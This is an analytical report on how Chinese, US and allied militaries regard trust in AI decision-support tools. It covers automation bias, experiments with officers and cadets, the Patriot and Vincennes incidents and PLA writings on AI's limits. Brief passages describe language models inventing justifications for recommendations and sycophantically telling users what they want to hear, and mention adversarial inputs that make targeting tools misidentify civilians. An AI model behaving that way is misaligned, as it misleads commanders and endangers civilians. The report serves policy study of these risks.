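# Trust in AI decision support in Chinese, US and allied military doctrine

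## What decision-support AI does, and where militaries write down their views of it

Decision-support AI is software that gives a commander or staff information, predictions, options or recommendations but does not apply force. Armed forces have used computers to support decisions for decades, at first with programs that followed hand-written rules. Current systems learn patterns from data, and some use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarize reports or draft plans. The US military has the Maven Smart System, Israel has Lavender and Gospel, Ukraine has Delta, and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been asking industry for similar tools. The main appeal is speed, because sensors collect far more data than analysts can read, and the side that understands it first can act first.

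Someone still has to judge how far to trust the output. A commander who rejects good advice loses the benefit of the system, while one who follows bad advice may bomb the wrong building or mistake a rival's exercise for an attack. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that leaders turn to AI to reduce uncertainty, but using it adds a new uncertainty about when the AI will fail.

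### From sensor data to an order

Staff at a military headquarters may want to know what a column of vehicles on a coast road is about to do. They receive satellite images, drone video, radio intercepts and written reports from nearby units, which software merges into one picture. A model then labels the vehicles as missile launchers, estimates that they will reach a firing position by dawn, and ranks three responses, with an air strike at the top. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call these functions describing, predicting and recommending, and note that a system may perform one or several of them. A staff officer reads the result and puts it into a briefing, and the commander decides whether to give the order.

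Errors can enter the data before any model runs. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) points out that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces. Data on the enemy are skewed toward what the available sensors can detect and what the enemy wants them to detect. Merging reports adds more errors, such as when two reports of one launcher are counted as two launchers.

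The labelling step is most likely to fail when the setting differs from the training data. A model trained on vehicles in a desert, for example, may do badly on a wet coast road. An enemy can also cause these errors deliberately. *Algorithms of war* (2023), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), raises the possibility of an attack that makes a targeting tool identify school buses as enemy vehicles.

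Prediction is harder still. CSET separates forecasts that rest on physical laws, such as how fast the column can travel, from forecasts of what people will do, such as whether its commander means to fire. No good models or directly observed data exist for the second kind, and data about combat are scarce anyway, so better engineering can't remove that uncertainty. If a language model writes up the recommendation, it may also state something false with confidence and invent a justification for it.

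These faults compound. If the software takes four steps, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Yet a screen that displays only the last step's confidence will still show 95%. The ICRC warns that with several layers of analysis, it becomes almost impossible to check the final output or trace an error in it to its source.

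Errors can also arise when people use the system's output. The order in which a tool ranks targets determines which ones the staff looks at first, and briefing slides rarely include the caveats behind the ranking. The commander may show automation bias, deferring to the machine despite contrary evidence. CSET also describes an organizational form of this bias, in which a headquarters gives a decision less time or fewer people because it thinks the software can handle it. AI may also help assess the damage after the strike. If that assessment repeats the original mislabelling, the next round of planning starts from the same mistake.

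### Advice, weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select a target and apply force without further human intervention. Decision-support AI provides information to people, who decide whether to use force. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, but Blanchard and Bruun observe that the same mistake by decision-support AI leads to harm only if a person both believes the output and acts on it. They conclude that safeguards for decision support must address whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. Decision support can also be used throughout the targeting cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing results afterwards, whereas autonomous weapons are used at the moment of attack.

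Military writers describe the human role as in, on or out of the loop. A human *in* the loop must act before the system can use force. A human *on* the loop watches and can intervene, but the system proceeds if nobody does. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts without human approval or oversight. The US Patriot air-defence missile system can switch from support tool to weapon with a change of setting. In manual mode, the operator has to engage the target that the system has found. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target itself, and a crew that watches is on the loop. Some vendors are also blurring the distinction between support tools and weapons. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues report in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI developers have begun advertising decision-support systems designed to act on battlefield data as well as analyse it.

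By definition, decision-support AI keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve any action. That person may give the decision little thought, so the requirement is less reassuring than it sounds.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system performs as required under stated conditions, so a vehicle detector that is right 95 percent of the time in summer trials has no known reliability in snow. *Trust* is what a commander believes about the system, and *reliance* is what the commander does with its output. Trust and reliance can differ, since an officer with thirty seconds to spare may rely on a tool he distrusts, and another may check a tool he trusts. *Calibrated trust* is reliance that rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Calibration can fail through automation bias or through *under-reliance*, which is rejecting machine advice that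 is better than one's own judgment.

*Final authority* is the right and duty of a human commander to make the decision and answer for it. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) ties it to the law of armed conflict, stating that where the law requires a decision, such as whether a person or object is a lawful target, a system's output may inform human judgement but must not replace it. Final authority is independent of reliance, so a commander who approves every recommendation unread still holds it in full and answers for the result.

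### Intelligentization and the "command brain"

Chinese writers discuss decision-support AI as part of *intelligentization*, the term for building AI into every part of military operations. It is the third stage in an official sequence. Mechanization gave the PLA machines and vehicles, informatization gave it networks and data, and intelligentization is supposed to add AI that can exploit the data. China's 2015 defence white paper referred only to informatized wars. The 2019 white paper added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon".

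The official texts offer little beyond that. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and had deliberately kept the definitions vague. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the US research organization CNA, surveyed 52 articles by unofficial writers in Chinese official media between 2017 and 2020. Most described intelligentized warfare without explicitly defining it.

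PLA theorists are more forthcoming about command. Their interest grew rapidly in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go and they began to ask how a machine might help a general. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a study by Iida for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the debate that followed. One influential idea was that the computer would go from being an external aid to the commander to being a "command brain" that makes decisions jointly with the human brain.

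Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences proposed in 2019 that AI's authority should depend on the level of war. AI would have command authority in tactical tasks such as missile defence, where human reactions are too slow, except in politically sensitive cases. It would take over part of the planning and resource allocation in campaigns, and would only assist with strategic decisions. Others went further, including Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University, who imagined AI that might one day make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Iida found no consensus on AI's role and no fixed term for joint human-machine decisions. Chinese passages on AI in "command" can therefore refer to advice, delegated decisions or both, and a reader has to check each time.

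The PLA also has its own reason to want good advice. Since 2015, its leaders have complained of "five incapables". Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, lists them as some commanders' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, conclude that the PLA sees decision-support AI as a way to compensate for such weaknesses. This is awkward because the officers who need help with their judgment must also evaluate the software.

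None of this amounts to a working command brain. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that the PLA's own research treats AI-enabled command as a distant prospect, and that outsiders lack the reliable information to measure how far the PLA has adopted AI.

### How much weight the sources bear

Government position papers are the most authoritative Chinese sources, because a defence white paper publicly commits the state. But these papers cover technology only briefly and are written for foreign as well as Chinese readers, and the latest defence white paper dates from 2019.

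The textbooks that officers study at the military academies come next. Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, relays the rule of thumb that a book with principal editors and an editorial committee is more likely to be authoritative than one with individually named authors. The problem with these textbooks is their age. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, rates the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* as the most authoritative text on strategy, above the 2020 edition from the National Defense University, which mostly repeats older thinking. The only authoritative public textbook on how the PLA would conduct a campaign dates from 2006 and does not take AI into account. The PLA issued trial guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but has never released the full text.

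PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, is far more current. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute translated a 2025 PLA Daily article on air warfare and credited it with "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", according to The Washington Times (2026). Publication in the paper shows that a view is acceptable, but not that it is policy. Most of the articles on AI are essays by named officers and academics, and China Brief's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* cautions that any one author may not reflect the institution's stance. The journals are more technical but carry the same risk, so they are most useful when many articles are read together. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*.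 A worry that recurs across such a set is better evidence of the PLA's views than a single officer's essay.

Procurement notices are the weakest statements of doctrine, but for some purposes they are the best evidence, because they were written for vendors and had little reason to exaggerate. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, and CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* adds 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded in the same years. These records show what units wanted and whom they hired, but not whether anything worked or whether a commander ever used it. Many of the requests look like small experiments, and classified purchases are missing. The requests have also gone offline, so other researchers cannot easily check how they were interpreted.

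Censorship affects every layer. Rules in force since March 2025 require websites that carry military information to vet it, and ban them from publishing undisclosed details of units, weapons and exercises. Hope (2025), in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, notes that the rules also forbid denigrating the Party's absolute leadership over the army. So when Chinese authors all agree on a question that touches political control, that is weak evidence of what they think. Access is also shrinking. The leading journal, *China Military Science*, appears to have been withdrawn from public circulation.

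The most authoritative US documents are binding. A presidential memorandum binds the agencies it addresses until a president withdraws or replaces it. Directives from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) impose standing duties on the armed forces, but only within their scope. The best known, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, stresses that the directive does not extend to decision support. Strategies announce aims and priorities, which a force can miss without breaking a rule. Service doctrine and its allied equivalents describe how staffs should work, and the US Air Force, NATO and Australia have all published doctrine on targeting. Officers' papers in professional journals are often the frankest documents, but they represent only the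 officers' own views.

Here too, governments commonly classify rules of engagement, detailed test results and the settings of particular systems, the information that would show whether published principles hold in practice. They also choose what to release, and can more easily publish a statement of principles than a record of failures.

A fair comparison uses the same kind of document from each side. The US counterpart of a Chinese academy instructor's essay is a war college essay. Comparing the instructor's essay with a Pentagon directive would make the Chinese side look speculative and the US side disciplined only because of what each chose to publish.

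This report uses "doctrine" broadly, to mean any published military statement of how a force should regard and use AI advice, and identifies each statement as a rule, textbook, newspaper essay or procurement document. In US and NATO usage, doctrine means approved publications on how forces should operate, a definition that would leave almost no Chinese material to compare. According to The Strategist's *China military watch*, the PLA's equivalent starts with the Party's guiding theory of war, followed by the Central Military Commission's strategic principles and then operational concepts and doctrine, with official media contributing ideas at the lower levels. New regulations on "military theory", the body of thought that shapes Chinese doctrine, took effect in March 2026. The PLA has not published the full text, so Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future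 Warfare*, had to reconstruct the regulations from press releases and newspaper articles.

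## How commanders come to trust machine advice too much or too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, staff watching a coast road might bomb a column that software has labelled as missile launchers, even though drone video shows fuel tankers. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The same staff might overlook real launchers because none appeared on the software's ranked list. Under-reliance is the opposite problem, in which the software correctly identifies the launchers but the staff overrule it.

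Much of the research on these mistakes comes from aviation and medicine. The most direct evidence about soldiers comes from a few recent experiments, mostly with trainees, and from accidents with air-defence systems.

### Why people defer to a machine, and why they refuse to

Checking advice takes effort, and people save effort where they can. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that automation bias may come from this habit, because the tool offers a ready-made answer. Workload and time pressure make people more likely to accept that answer unchecked. An analyst who could go back to the original imagery for one target in an hour mostly can't do so for forty in the same time.

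A good record also makes people check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a system more reliable can therefore leave its users worse at catching the errors that remain. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, gives the everyday example of Tesla's then president, who tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

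Interface design affects whether even highly trained users notice that something is wrong. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. The cockpit produced so many alerts at once that the pilots struggled to recognise what was happening. According to the CSET study, years of automated flying may also have eroded the skills the pilots needed at that moment. A headquarters that lets software do its routine analysis runs a similar risk, because its staff get less practice at the work they are supposed to check.

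Responsibility also affects how far officers defer to machines. An officer who acts on his own judgment is responsible for any mistake, but the blame seems to spread if a machine recommended the action and superiors approved the machine. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral buffering", an often unconscious way of avoiding guilt. Organizations can also build deference into their procedures. If standing orders require staff to follow an algorithm more closely than its accuracy warrants, an officer who obeys them isn't showing a personal bias. The fault lies with whoever wrote the orders, so training the officer won't fix it.

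Commanders may also trust machine advice too little, for several reasons. People who see a machine fail may stop using it even if it is normally very reliable. People who are confident in their own ability tend to discount advice, sometimes unfairly, and people who know nothing about a technology may fear it. Officers may also reject advice to avoid blame. Psychologists have found that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, so an officer may expect less blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one.

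### What the experiments measured

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested these ideas on 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several US allies. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

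People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know.

The curve shows reliance, though, which is a bias only when the advice is wrong. Participants also did barely better in practice than if they had guessed between two options, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The participants who did poorly in practice provide better evidence of calibration. When the advice changed their minds, they switched to the right answer only about half the time if they had little AI background, but nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot.

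Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The weakest performers most needed help, but they followed the AI at about the same rate however the researchers described it. The strongest followed a well-tested AI about 20% of the time and one still in testing 16% of the time.

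The Chinese participants were urban members of the general public, so the study can't show how PLA officers would behave. The military participants in the later experiments came from the United States and Australia.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the results. The US military draws its generals and admirals from this group, and nearly 100 of the officers gave usable answers. Each read nine descriptions of a war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in that technology. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed.

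Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of an arms race makes officers less careful.

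Future officers may demand less of AI than today's senior officers do. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission.

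In a separate survey at the war colleges, Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, compared a baseline group with four groups whose scenarios varied the level of decision and whether a human or a machine had oversight. Trust was lowest, 18.8% below the baseline, for strategic decisions under machine oversight. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, officers supported adopting the technology more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they have doubts about. If so, they may use tools they distrust, and a survey of their trust would not predict how much they rely on those tools.

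All three surveys share this weakness because they recorded what officers said about hypothetical systems. Many of these systems were also closer to weapons than to staff tools that rank options.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all counted rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, AI background and skill in the practice rounds.

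Cadets also switched answers more often when they were told the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time) than when they were told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so a "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, even though the cadets' behavior looks like calibrated trust.

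West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the result, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, earned a little course credit and took the test three years after the civilians, and they may simply have tried harder.

The same experiment's figures for under-reliance are probably far too high. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, but only about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to turn down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. According to the paper, the analysis kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, make about 524 rounds in total. The analysis counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so,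 cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would be counted as rejecting good advice.

Stronger evidence that trainees ignore AI comes from Australia. In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had on-screen labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

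The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips, participants made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, firing at people who posed no threat, and correct labels did not measurably improve their decisions. The researchers had told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

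The Australian result probably applies better to gunners than to commanders. A gunner can see the rifle for himself, so he can ignore a label. A commander who reads that a column contains missile launchers is often far from the column and may have no evidence other than the software's report.

These experiments used brief identifications and labels, whereas a language model gives its advice in fluent prose. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2023 that people naturally tend to believe things that speak authoritatively, as language models do. His worry is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. Military Strategy Magazine describes a trial of language models with staff officers at the US Army War College, which found weaknesses in the models' calculation, spatial reasoning and memory. Those findings concern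 the quality of the advice more than how far officers believed it.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis allow a rare comparison, because the two services developed different habits in using similar technology. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them, and both can either leave firing to the crew or fire without human action. When the crew decides, it has to judge whether the machine has identified the target correctly, which is the same problem a user of decision-support AI faces.

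The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War, and critics later said its crews' training had emphasized rote drills over judgment. Crews learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", a phrase that Kahn and colleagues quote in the CSET study.

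Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites figures from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. There were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate system would raise mostly false alarms. If it mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would flag 41 friendly flights alongside the nine real attacks. A crew that had learned to engage early therefore needed to become much more suspicious of the system's warnings.

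Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the campaign. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. According to Breaking Defense, those shootdowns accounted for two of only 11 Patriot launches, and the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced new measures to put humans firmly in control.

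In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved engaging a wrongly identified target. The crew could have refused but had no good basis for doing so. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The Navy favored human judgment over automation. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction.

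In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. Stress seems to have made them see the threat they expected rather than defer to the machine.

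The comparison supports the claim that training and organization change how far people rely on similar technology, but it rests on a handful of accidents in different wars. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it can't show what that crew had learned. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, offers a different explanation of the same accidents, putting much of the blame on a gap between the developers and users of military software. In an earlier Patriot failure, long continuous operation made the system's tracking less precise. Specialists had written a patch for the fault but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a reboot.

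The two explanations are compatible, since a crew can't learn to watch for a fault that nobody has told it about, but they suggest different remedies. If training is the main problem, a military can improve how crews rely on the systems it already has. If Ding is right, it also needs to bring users into development much earlier.

### When a human check helps

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a human check is worth. Suppose a commander must choose between two options, one of which is right, and the machine recommends one of them. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *c* the probability that the commander rejects wrong advice, and *o* the probability that the commander rejects right advice. The commander ends up with the right option either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so the probability that the team is right is

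*p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose a commander catches only 20% of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.2) and overrules 5% of its correct advice (*o* = 0.05). If the advice is right 90% of the time, the commander and machine together are right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If the advice is right only 60% of the time, that probability drops to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65.

If the same commander would be right 80% of the time without advice, the machine helps only if *p* exceeds 0.8. Suppose a headquarters gets used to a tool that is right 90% of the time in exercises. If it takes the same habits to a war in which the tool is right 60% of the time, it would do better to switch the tool off.

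The table compares this deferential commander with a more alert one, who catches 60% of the machine's errors without wrongly overruling it any more often.

| Probability of choosing the right option | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Commander alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deferential commander with advice (*c* = 0.2, *o* = 0.05) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
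| Alert commander with advice (*c* = 0.6, *o* = 0.05) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.915 |

The deferential commander's team never does better than the better of its two members. He wrongly overrules some of a good machine's right answers and accepts too many of a bad machine's wrong ones. Lushenko cites studies in which real human-AI teams also did worse than their more capable member alone. The alert commander's team does better than either of its members at all three levels of machine reliability. The two commanders differ only in how many errors they catch.

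The example leaves out a lot. With more than two options, rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee choosing the right one, so the formula is too optimistic. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a machine recommends 100 strikes and 90 of them are justified. The deferential commander stops two of the ten unjustified strikes and four or five of the justified ones. He is right less often than the machine, but a military that cares far more about wrongful strikes than missed targets might still want him to review the machine's advice.

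Even then, his value depends on the two strikes he stops. If he approves everything, *c* and *o* are both zero, and the team is as reliable as the machine. Requiring a human to approve each decision therefore adds safety only if that person can detect errors. Rejecting advice at random doesn't help when the machine is right more than half the time, because he would reject more good advice than bad.

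Sometimes it is safer to leave control to the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. They still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft. This is sensible for a brief, repeated manoeuvre governed by physics that engineers understand well, but a judgment about what an enemy column intends to do is much harder to leave to a computer.

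In the formula, the same value of *p* can give very different results with different commanders, so a reliability figure for the software isn't enough. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that militaries should judge how well the human and the machine work together instead of concentrating on the model's reliability.

To catch a machine's errors, a commander needs time and some source of information other than its output. Both become scarcer as systems draw on more data. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety audits, points out in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that when a model bases a conclusion on thousands of data points, a person can't realistically check them all to see whether the conclusion is wrong.

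## Why each military doubts the advice itself

Commanders are more likely to catch a machine's errors if they know what causes them. Chinese and US authors mostly blame the same causes: training data from settings unlike the one where the system is used, unfamiliar conditions, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and enemies who tamper with the inputs. They differ most on data, because the PLA has not fought a war in more than four decades and so has little recent combat data.

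### Chinese doubts from 2020 to 2022

The most detailed account of early Chinese doubts is *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which Sam Bresnick wrote for CSET in 2024. He searched a March 2023 snapshot of CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for articles whose titles or abstracts mentioned AI together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. He found 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022, read them all, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to building or fielding military AI. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

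Openly criticizing the PLA can damage an author's career, so Bresnick also read recommendations as signs of weakness. For example, he took a call for China to build better sensors to mean that its existing ones fell short. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, though he may have mistaken some routine calls for progress as complaints.

The table uses his headings and gives examples of the doubts he collected about whether AI systems are trustworthy. The last column applies each doubt to the vehicles on the coast road.

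| Concern | What Chinese authors wrote | What it could mean for a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Machine learning is a "black box", which makes it risky in nuclear command or early warning | Staff can't see why the software calls the vehicles launchers |
| Controllability | Humans may not be able to control AI fully, so its use needs restrictions | A tool linked to other systems passes on a target before anyone has approved it |
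| Reliability | Unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely | The software labels the same vehicle correctly one day and wrongly the next |
| Robustness and security | Deceptive inputs can fool neural networks | Netting makes a launcher look like a truck |
| Predictability | Unpredictable systems raise the risk of accidents and mistakes | Staff can't tell in advance which vehicles the software will get wrong |
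| Bias | Bias is a significant concern in image recognition | The software mislabels one type of vehicle far more often than others |

Bresnick lists eight examples under explainability and only one under bias, but he chose them as illustrations, so the numbers don't show how common each worry was. Many of the authors thought current AI suited only narrow tasks with clear limits and could not make value judgments or tell combatants from civilians. They still favored developing it because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

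The study records what these authors believed, which may not match the state of the PLA's technology. Those outside the PLA probably lacked access to sensitive projects, and those inside may not have been free to describe them. Bresnick does not claim that any of the authors influenced policy. None of his search terms covered command or decision-making, so he probably missed articles about decision support. Several of the doubts in the table were originally about autonomous weapons. Nearly all of the articles also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

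### Data from the wrong war

Even a good detector can mislead if the examples it learns from come in the wrong proportions. Suppose a detector recognizes 90% of missile launchers and mistakes 5% of ordinary trucks for launchers. In an exercise with 1,000 launchers and 1,000 trucks, it would label 900 launchers and 50 trucks as launchers, so about 95% of those labels would be right. On a wartime road with 100 launchers and 1,900 trucks, the same detector would label 90 launchers and 95 trucks as launchers, so fewer than half would be right. Staff who learned to trust the detector in the exercise and bombed every vehicle it labeled a launcher would hit more trucks than launchers.

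The PLA depends heavily on exercises for training data, since China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Authors in CSET's sample wrote that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in war. Some doubted that even real battles would supply good data, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. In the coast-road example, someone would have to establish which vehicles were launchers before using the images to train a model.

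The PLA also fails to use some of the data it has. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military records are on paper and that units seldom digitize them. If units also exaggerate their exercise results, a model trained on those results will learn the exaggeration.

One remedy is simulation. Nouwens reports that the PLA sees AI-enabled simulation as a way to train troops who lack war experience and to produce data for an eventual "command brain". But a simulated enemy behaves as its designers expect. If PLA planners are wrong about how the US Navy would fight, the model will learn their mistake, and running more simulations won't correct it. Some Chinese authors propose methods that need fewer examples, such as transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on a related problem. These methods help more with recognizing a rare vehicle than with predicting what an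 enemy general will do.

The United States has two decades of data from Afghanistan, Iraq and other recent wars, including a vast amount of drone video. Much of it would be poorly suited to a war between major powers, so it may give the United States less of a lead over China than its volume suggests. US drones in Afghanistan flew over an enemy with no air force and little ability to jam them, and their operators were often looking for small groups of men or pickup trucks. In a war over Taiwan, operators would be looking for warships and mobile missile launchers while China tried to jam, blind or shoot down the sensors.

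The old data should still be useful for tasks that change less, such as predicting when an engine will fail. US forces have also gained a lot of experience running data systems in wartime, which the PLA can't get from exercises. But no two major powers have fought each other with modern sensors and missiles, so neither side has data from the kind of war it fears most.

### Unfamiliar conditions and unexplained answers

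Even a model trained on plentiful data can fail when conditions differ from those in the data. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also compare aerial photographs of Houston, Germany and Russia, where the landscapes look so different that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston might not work in the other two. In war, conditions can change even faster, because each side changes its behavior as soon as it learns what the other can detect.

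Language models can fail in a similar way when a crisis departs from the history in their training data. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An adviser like this would be most dangerous in a new kind of crisis, because it could present an answer taken from past events as though it were based on the latest reports.

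Opaque reasoning makes these errors harder to catch. Suppose most of the launchers in a model's training photographs were on wet roads. The model might learn to recognize wet roads, and it would still score well on any test with similar photographs. In the field, it would label fuel tankers as launchers whenever it rained. An officer who could see what the model was relying on would spot the fault quickly, but the screen shows only the label and a confidence score.

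Some of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's study feared that commanders would not trust recommendations that nobody could explain, which could lead them to rely on the systems too little. US authors worry instead that language models can invent a justification on request. CSET warns that these models may also make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. Sycophancy, the models' tendency to give answers that users appear to want, could make the invented reasons more persuasive. An explanation therefore helps a commander only if it describes what actually produced the recommendation, which he usually cannot check.

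### Deception and poisoned data

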